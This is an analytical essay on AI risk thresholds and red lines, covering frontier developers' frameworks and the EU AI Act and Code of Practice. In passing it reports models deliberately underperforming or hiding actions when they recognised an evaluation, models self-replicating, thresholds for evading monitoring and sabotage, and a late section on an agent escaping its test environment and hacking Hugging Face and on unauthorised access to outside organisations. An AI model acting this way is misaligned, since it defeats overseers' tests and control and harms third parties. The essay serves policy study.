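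Even the most testable of these leaves room for dispute. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. They said that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication, but they had given the models the necessary tools and told them to make the copies. The models did not cross the line if an instruction counts as human approval, but the result is strong evidence that they did if the line concerns what a model could do without approval.

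The red line on deception protects the tests for the other four, and it is the hardest to enforce. National Technical Committee 260 cites industry reports of models that recognised an evaluation and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Testers know about these cases because the concealment failed, so they cannot tell how many others they have missed.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. It does not specify what the red lines should be, though its organisers suggested examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot shut down. Nobody can test whether a red line has been breached until governments choose and define the lines.

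Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is already law, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. As adopted, it bans eight practices:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar effects
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
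- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack

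A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These red lines restrict conduct, so an inspector mostly needs records rather than a capability test. The inspector can check logs to see whether a company collected images of faces from the internet, or visit a workplace to see whether the employer has installed an emotion detector. Manipulation is harder to prove, because the regulator must show that the technique materially distorted people's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. The bans are also narrower in purpose than the Beijing lines. They limit what people do with AI, and none would stop a developer from training a model that could help build a weapon.

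### Capabilities that feed every other category

Automated AI research fits poorly on a list of harms. A model that speeds up AI research does not injure anyone directly, but other models may sooner become able to help build weapons, attack networks or escape control as a result. The California law has no separate route for automated AI research, and the November proposal has no hazard level for it. The tests based on the Shanghai framework include uncontrolled AI research, and the Beijing statement addresses self-improvement without human approval, but research that people approve can still accelerate the other risks.

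A threshold for automated research is therefore most useful if crossing it changes how a developer applies its other thresholds. Suppose models gain 2 points a month on a cyber test and the developer tests every six months. It needs a 12-point safety margin so that models don't cross the cyber threshold between tests. If automated research makes progress five times faster, models gain 10 points a month, and the developer must either widen the margin to 60 points or test about every five weeks. A developer that treats automated research as a separate category could add safeguards for that category but leave the cyber margin at 12 points.

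Deception needs similar treatment, since it makes results in the other categories less reliable. Raman and colleagues give it a category of its own, but their case study treats deception during evaluations as a risk that applies across the other categories. If a developer finds such deception, the sensible response is to stop relying on low scores in biology and cybersecurity until testers have better evidence.

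### Harms that resist thresholds

Raman and colleagues' 2025 paper has a broader list than most, with eight categories: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity (including sexual images of children or of people who did not consent), discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops and new policy proposals, they widened it to include gradual harms from AI in important areas of life, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses that deepen inequality. Their definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety or human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social values, whether from misuse, system failure or a chain of events.

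Raman and colleagues argue that a list limited to advanced capabilities diverts attention from present dangers and lets the industry avoid responsibility for long-term effects. To make a wider list workable, they recommend that developers leave safety margins, test how capabilities and models interact, and compare each model with a suitable baseline to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. Developers should also estimate likelihood and severity where they can, add qualitative judgements of impact, and set thresholds with many outside groups. Raman and colleagues prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, but they do not draw explicit red lines themselves.

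There is a strong case for including discrimination, because it can do great harm without any single disaster. Suppose employers use one model to screen 2 million applications a year from members of a minority, and it wrongly rejects an extra 0.5% of them. Applicants would lose 10,000 chances of an interview each year, but no single incident would come near California's severity threshold. The harm also doesn't depend on a dangerous capability, so a more capable model might discriminate less.

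Some kinds of threshold can work for discrimination, however. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer accepts 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, which is low enough to call for an explanation. But the threshold applies to one employer's results, so the same model might pass at one company and fail at another, depending on the jobs, the applicants and the instructions it receives. A developer can test for bias before release, but employers who use the model should be responsible for checking this threshold because they have the evidence needed to apply it.

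It is much harder to set a threshold for erosion of trust. If the share of people who trust the news falls from 40% to 35% in three years, nobody can say how much of the fall one model caused, or what its developer should have done when the figure reached 37%. Raman and colleagues count misinformation among the severe effects of current models, but concede that it is arguably not yet intolerable. A developer can measure something closer to the model, such as how often it agrees to write false news stories. But if people make 100 million such requests a year, a model that refuses 99% of them still writes a million false stories.

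## Writing a trigger for each category

After choosing its harm categories, a developer has to write down what would make it act in each one. Each trigger needs to specify who the model helps, what that help lets them do, what baseline that help is compared with, how severe the harm would be, and what evidence counts.

Changing one of these parts can change the verdict on the same model. Suppose 4% of biology graduates can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 6% with a chatbot from 2023 and 9% with a new model. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the new model crosses it when compared with the search engine but not when compared with the chatbot. Among experienced virologists, the new model might raise the success rate from 60% to 65%, far short of doubling it.

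### The thresholds of three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the one for non-novel chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the one for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new agent without recruiting the specialist they would otherwise need, one of a few hundred world leaders in the field. Another threshold covers misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the last covers automated research.

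Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the gap that Mythos Preview exposed in April was still there in July. It deals with legal definitions of catastrophe, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. Each of the four thresholds comes with safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and a separate list of what it plans to do itself. The thresholds bind the company less than they seem to, because it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

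OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI studies some other dangers, including nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, but sets no thresholds for them. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still used the 2025 wording to classify Astra in September.

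Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers more categories with shorter triggers. A model reaches a critical capability level when, without safeguards, it could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels in CBRN and misalignment for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Category and threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | How severe |
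|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them | No baseline | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Weapons: Anthropic, novel | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new agent without a top specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Weapons: OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
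| Weapons: OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full production cycle | No baseline | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Weapons: Google, tracked and critical | People with low to medium resources | Cause harm in Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Significant if tracked, severe if critical |
| Cyberattacks: OpenAI, High | Anyone | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks | Same as High for weapons |
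| Cyberattacks: OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or attack hardened targets in new ways | No baseline | "Catastrophe" |
| Cyberattacks: Google, critical | Anyone | Carry out high-impact attacks | No generative AI | Severe |
| Research: Anthropic | The developer | Replace all its researchers, or double the rate of AI progress | Expected and past rates without much AI help | Threats to international security or the balance of power |
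| Research: OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | Work as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | An early warning, with no direct harm |
| Research: OpenAI, Critical | The developer | Automate AI research fully, or produce a new generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Oversight can no longer keep up |
| Research: Google, critical (two levels) | The developer | Speed up AI progress substantially, or do all the work of any Google team improving AI | Historical rates, or the cost of the human team | Possibly catastrophic |
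| Misaligned AI: Anthropic | Nobody | Commit sabotage from a position of trust and access | No baseline | Irreversibly higher odds of a global catastrophe |
| Misaligned AI: Google, tracked | Nobody | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight | No baseline | Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Manipulation: Google, critical (exploratory) | Anyone | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No generative AI | Severe |

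The weapons triggers specify a type of person, because the main worry is that people who lack the skill today will gain it. The cyber triggers mostly don't specify a type of attacker, although automating an attack helps a state with a thousand hackers less than it helps a gang of five. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and EU law, does specify small organisations in a similar cyber trigger.

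That document also shows how loosely a trigger can be tied to severity. Its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical triggers almost word for word, but severe harm now includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, instead of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar figure is more than a hundred times lower, yet the capability that triggers each tier has not changed. Either the trigger is too lax for the smaller harm, or it is stricter than necessary for the larger one, or the severity figure had little influence on where OpenAI set the trigger.

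OpenAI's compliance document also has tiers for loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* lacks. A model reaches the second tier if it can do sustained work at an expert's level and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation, which it prefers to handle by monitoring for misuse after release.

### What counts as evidence

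OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. It weighs all the evidence together, so a score alone does not decide the matter.

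Many of these tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not that it has one. A novice trying to grow a pathogen needs correct answers about laboratory technique, so a model that gets 40% of such questions right probably can't help enough. A model that gets 95% right may still be unable to guide a clumsy beginner through weeks of failed experiments. As models improve, more of them score well on the easy tests, and the developer has to rely on slower and less certain evidence. OpenAI relied on internal evaluations and expert assessments when it wrote in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level.

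Google sets "alert thresholds" for its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, experts judge how close it is to the critical level. If they think it is still far off, Google may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but an outsider cannot tell whether Google moved the threshold for that reason or because it had become inconvenient.

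For automated research, Google's own pace of progress is good evidence of what its models can do, because Google does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at speeding up AI research. But a test for weapons has to allow for extra effort, because criminals may work harder than Google does to get a model's help with a weapon.

### Working through "double the rate of progress"

Anthropic has reworded its automated-research threshold twice since February 2026. In principle the threshold covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. A model can reach it in two ways.

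One way models could meet Anthropic's threshold is by being able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, an AI workforce costing $4 billion would meet the threshold, but one costing $6 billion would not. Google's version requires roughly comparable costs, so the $4 billion workforce would probably not meet it.

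The other is by speeding up AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect double the normal rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, and its footnote explains the arithmetic. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, and doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

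Reading "double" as twice the yearly gain gives 18-fold, which is far too low. The speed-up is the logarithm of the observed gain divided by the logarithm of the normal gain. For an 18-fold year, that is log 18 ÷ log 9, or about 1.3 times the normal rate, and for a 27-fold year it is 1.5 times.

Anthropic counts a doubling only if automated research could plausibly account for much of it, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. If a company bought 27 times as much computing power and its algorithms improved 3-fold, the total gain would be 81-fold, but its models would not cross the threshold. If computing power grew by the usual 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the same total. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year, so AI tools would have to triple the speed of algorithmic research to double the overall speed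 of progress.

Progress must also be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate is 9-fold a year but the fastest past rate was 12-fold, the required rate rises from 81-fold to 144-fold a year.

Before April, the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that people could also read this as doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If progress grew only with the square root of research effort, doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by about 41%, and doubling the speed of progress would require four times the productivity.

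The July revision settled a harder case, in which a chip shortage would slow progress from 9-fold to 3-fold a year but AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, because log 9 is twice log 3. Under Anthropic's rule, the models still have not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before the shortage and may simply continue at that pace. The rule suits its purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. It would be a poor test of how much a company depends on AI models that do its research and might sabotage it, but Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI that covers this risk.

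Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, but the policy does not specify an index for measuring them. The figures 9 and 81 measure effective computing power. Progress could double on one set of benchmarks and rise by a fifth on another. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had already written that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

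The developers also differ in when they would notice a crossing. Anthropic counts progress that it expects, so it can act on a forecast, though outsiders can hardly check that forecast. A model reaches Google's acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up AI development substantially. OpenAI has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging one is an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks instead of about twenty, with that pace sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, AI would make as much progress in that time as it normally makes in fifteen months.

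### Words nobody can measure

Most of the triggers depend on an adjective or adverb, such as "significantly" help, "meaningful" assistance or "substantially" accelerating. In a trial where 5% of novices succeed without a model and 8% succeed with it, the text would allow one assessor to call the 60% relative increase significant and another to dismiss it as a gain of three percentage points.

Some phrases are easier to test than others. OpenAI's High trigger for cyberattacks refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, whereas Meta's equivalent, which SaferAI quotes in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describes the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network with fully updated software and multi-factor authentication. A tester could build that network. Anthropic's comparison with a world-leading specialist can also be tested, at least in principle, since testers could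 give one team the model and another the specialist and compare their designs.

Even a detailed trigger can become looser when a company applies it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, "without human intervention". In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model met this level, but described it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that found only minor flaws, with somebody checking in once a day, could fit that description without meeting the original definition. Neither version specifies how many systems count as "many".

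A developer can word a trigger in general terms and still publish, before testing each model, which results would count as a crossing. Otherwise it decides what a word like "significant" means when it already has a finished model to sell. There is a case for keeping the trigger itself general. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, saying that tests chosen early might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. Anterola and colleagues found that question sets on biology stopped distinguishing between models, so a trigger tied to one of them would have needed rewriting.

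### Baselines that move with competitors

The baselines in the table are mostly fixed, which prevents risk creep, but they become harder to use over time. To measure uplift against the tools of 2021, testers need a control group that uses no later AI, which is hard to arrange now that AI is built into search engines and many students have never studied without it.

Competitors' models matter again later, when a company decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Google considers the capabilities of other public models and how well their developers protect them. If other models are equally capable and poorly protected, it considers the added risk of releasing its own probably low. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase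 overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Suppose a model would cause 10 units of harm a year without safeguards, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent 90% of it while a rival's prevent only 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they prevented 60% and still be ahead of the rival, but the harm done through its model would rise from 1 unit to 4. If the attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, the world is not much worse off, which is the best argument for taking rivals into account. If not, the extra 3 units are new harm. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should then stop the change, but to apply it the company would have to know what attackers would otherwise have done.

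Anthropic allows such comparisons but sets conditions on them. When it judges that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on its own contribution being small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of going ahead. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These conditions make the argument harder to use, but every developer can still make it about the others, which is its main weakness. SaferAI warns that comparisons with competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

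### Thresholds with no stated test

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, points out that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail. An outsider who wanted to verify that a model was below High in self-improvement would have the written definition of High but no score to compare the model's results with.

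xAI's experience suggests why developers avoid publishing such scores. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, people could notice the discrepancy only because the draft included numbers.

### SaferAI's scores for stated risk tolerance

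SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 25% means the company has partly addressed the point with little detail, and "we may" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. The overall score is the average of four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. OpenAI follows with 33%, Google DeepMind has 20%, and Cohere is last with 8%.

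SaferAI graded thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, where OpenAI scored highest at 28%, Meta scored 27%, and the median was 17%. This dimension includes risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI wanted companies to state it as a risk threshold, but one of its criteria required only a description in words, such as a scenario for each harm category. All twelve companies still scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance.

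The scores measure what companies have published, so a company could score well with clear thresholds that are far too high, or badly because it keeps careful internal limits private. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. For Anthropic, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The replacement would probably do little better on risk tolerance. Anthropic now promises to analyse the absolute risk remaining for each threat and to give an overall assessment, which is more than most of its competitors offer. But none of its four thresholds includes a probability of harm, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would accept a one in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year or only one in 100,000.

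## Meeting the EU Code's test for each risk and for all risks together

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to decide for themselves how much risk to accept and to justify that decision. The duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the article's four obligations: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

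The Act does not specify what an adequate assessment looks like, so the European Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) on 10 July 2025. The relevant part is its safety and security chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it must show this another way. CSET explains that regulators will assume signatories who follow the Code are complying with the Act, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

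The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

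### Finding and analysing the risks

Under the Code's first commitment, a provider writes a framework that describes how it will assess and limit risk. Under the second, it identifies the risks, starting with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider examples including major accidents, lost privacy and concentration of power. It then keeps the risks on its list that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

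That definition can exclude many risks. Discrimination is among the examples, but a recruitment tool built on a weaker model may discriminate just as badly. A provider could therefore conclude that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities and exclude it.

Four specified risks always stay on the list. The provider must define tiers for each, which are levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes sample tiers for three of the four.

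| Specified risk | What it covers | METR's sample tier |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Attacks or accidents, including through much lower barriers for attackers or much greater impact | Guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Completing half of realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than doubling researchers' speed (a second tier covers sabotage inside the company) |
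| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Solving half of attack challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do | Left blank |

The third commitment is to analyse each risk. The provider gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It continues to monitor the risk after release. The estimate can be a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. But ratings cannot be added up, which becomes a problem when the provider has to judge all its risks together.

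### Measure 4.1

The fourth commitment is to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.1 contains the rules. For each risk it has identified, the provider must define tiers that meet three conditions:

- They refer to model capabilities. They may also take in the model's propensities (what it tends to do), estimates of risk or other suitable metrics.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

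A provider may use another kind of criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the specified four. It must then describe how it will use its tiers or criteria to judge the risks, and justify why using them that way ensures that the risks are acceptable.

The rule on alternatives is awkward for manipulation, which has no tier in METR's template or in OpenAI's compliance document. OpenAI sets none because it prefers to monitor for misuse after release. Monitoring may well deal with manipulation better than a capability test would, but on a plain reading, Measure 4.1 does not allow it to replace a tier.

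The third condition ensures that a company always has a limit its models have not yet reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, and GPT-6.2 Sol has already reached Critical in cybersecurity. To satisfy the Code, a company that relied on that scale alone would have to add a higher tier, describe the safeguards that tier would need, and estimate when one of its models will reach it. The estimate can show that a company is late in building those safeguards. If they take nine months to build and the company estimates a 40% chance of reaching the tier within six, it should already have started.

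Making a tier measurable is easier than justifying it. A laboratory can test whether a model solves half of a set of eight-hour attack challenges. But METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm, and a provider needs some mapping of this kind to argue that the risk below the tier is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 as calling for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The measure's actual wording is looser. It allows tiers defined by capabilities alone, so a provider can follow the Code without ever expressing its limit as a probability of harm.

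### The safety margin and the decision

When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin appropriate to each risk, though the Code gives no figures for this margin. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model improving after the assessment. It also has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off.

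Company frameworks tend to cover the first two allowances, but the last can matter as much. Suppose a model without safeguards would contribute to 2 serious incidents a year, and the provider's limit is 0.1. In tests the safeguards stop 97% of attempts, leaving 0.06 incidents a year, so the model passes. If the provider allows for attackers getting through twice as often as its testers did, the safeguards stop only 94%, leaving 0.12 incidents a year, so the model fails.

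Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must first reduce them. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting or withholding the model, or recalling one already on the market. The provider must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

### The overall risk

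Measure 4.1 requires the provider to determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and to justify its conclusions on both. The Code does not define overall systemic risk or provide a rule for combining individual risks.

If passing on every risk always meant passing overall, the Code's reference to overall risk would have no effect. EU lawyers generally avoid such readings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, but it takes into account *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. A provider might still argue for this reading, and the wording gives it some support, since the provider applies its criteria to each risk separately to reach its conclusions on both individual and overall risk.

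Another objection to the argument is that limits on single risks cannot cap the total risk, because the Code's list of risks is open-ended. Suppose a provider has four independent risks, each with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe per year against a limit of 0.5%, and a more thorough search finds four more at the same level. Every risk still passes, but the estimated chance of at least one catastrophe per year rises from about 1.2% to about 2.4%.

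METR points out that the Code requires some process for judging aggregate risk without prescribing one, and refers developers to three examples. The first is a tolerance such as a 10% annual chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This can combine several categories, because both a criminal and an escaped model could cause that damage, but it covers only one outcome. The second is a list of severe outcomes to avoid, which has the same limitation unless the provider also decides how much combined risk it would accept from them. The third multiplies likelihood by impact, which measures a single risk, so the provider would still need a rule for combining the results. METR's sample text lists the evidence a developer would consider and commits the developer to a decision on overall risk, but does not explain how the evidence would lead to that decision.

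Company practice adds little guidance, because frameworks often have no rule for judging the risks together. Anthropic does promise an overall assessment in its framework.

In July 2026, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories. These clauses let a provider accept more risk because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports the AI Office's position that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That makes it harder for a provider to justify a high total risk by pointing to a competitor. The Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility addresses who should manage and oversee risk within a company. A provider can meet the Code's standard on responsibility by, for example, giving oversight to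 a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. Those people would be well placed to judge the total risk, since each technical team sees mainly its own category.

The overall test matters more now because the EU has delayed a similar one. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed obligations including the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, one of which requires that overall residual risk be acceptable. Providers of general-purpose models have no such delay. Before testing, a provider should write down what total risk it would refuse to accept, whichever method it chooses, because a limit chosen after seeing the results justifies very little.

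### Who sets the tolerance

The main criticism of the Code is that providers choose their own limits. Suppose two companies each estimate that their new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The first has a limit of 1 in 100 and releases its model, but the second cannot release its own because its limit is 1 in 100,000. Both have followed the procedure, provided the AI Office accepts the first company's justification.

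CSET acknowledges this, but replies that a provider which has fixed its criteria in advance cannot relax them to suit a release. This does constrain providers, but less than it sounds. A provider need only confirm its framework two weeks before putting a model on the market. It may also update the framework later "as appropriate", and the Code sets no waiting period before new criteria take effect. Companies do make such changes, as Anthropic did when it reworded its threshold for automated research twice in 2026.

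The Code does ensure that the AI Office can see the change. The provider must log what changed in each update and why, and must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of its approval. The provider's report on each model must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If a provider wrote that its case depended on people evading its identity checks less than 5% of the time, and monitoring later found 8%, it would have to reassess the model and update the report. The AI Office could hold the provider to this without deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

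The public sees much less, because a provider has to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even the AI Office may miss important decisions, because providers have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and can present value judgements as technical details. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20, and the tier is 50%. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if they are left out. OpenAI chose the cautious method, but a provider that counted refusals as failures could stay below a tier without changing the tier's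 wording. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, so that providers have to report what they chose at each. This would make their choices comparable, but it would not set a common limit.

The Code comes close to setting a standard of acceptable risk in only one place. A model that was already on the market when the safety chapter appeared can serve as a "safe reference model", even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as its provider knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model that is no more capable than the reference model and has no new dangers can then qualify for lighter duties, which in effect makes the models of mid-2025 the default standard.

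The reply to the criticism therefore holds for a provider that moves its limit without a good reason, but not for one whose limit was lax from the start. In the second case, the AI Office would have to reject the provider's justification for the limit. It has grounds to do so, since the Code requires the justification to show that the criteria ensure acceptable risk, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. It is less clear that the office has the capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

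### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

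OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

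Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Code's rule on proceeding covers development and a provider's own use as well as sales. However, the Code requires the full assessment, including the judgement on overall risk, in only three situations. A provider must do it before a model goes on the market, when there is reason to believe that the case for the model no longer holds, and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for the most capable models it has on the market. During development, lighter tests at set points are enough unless their results show that more is needed. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may therefore do damage before anyone has had to decide whether its overall risk is acceptable.

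## Making thresholds equally strict for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy

A developer that sets its own limits, as the EU's Code allows, can easily make some stricter than others without noticing. Two thresholds are equally strict if they allow the same amount of risk. But there are at least four ways to measure that risk, and thresholds that match on one measure may differ widely on another.

### Four meanings of "equally strict"

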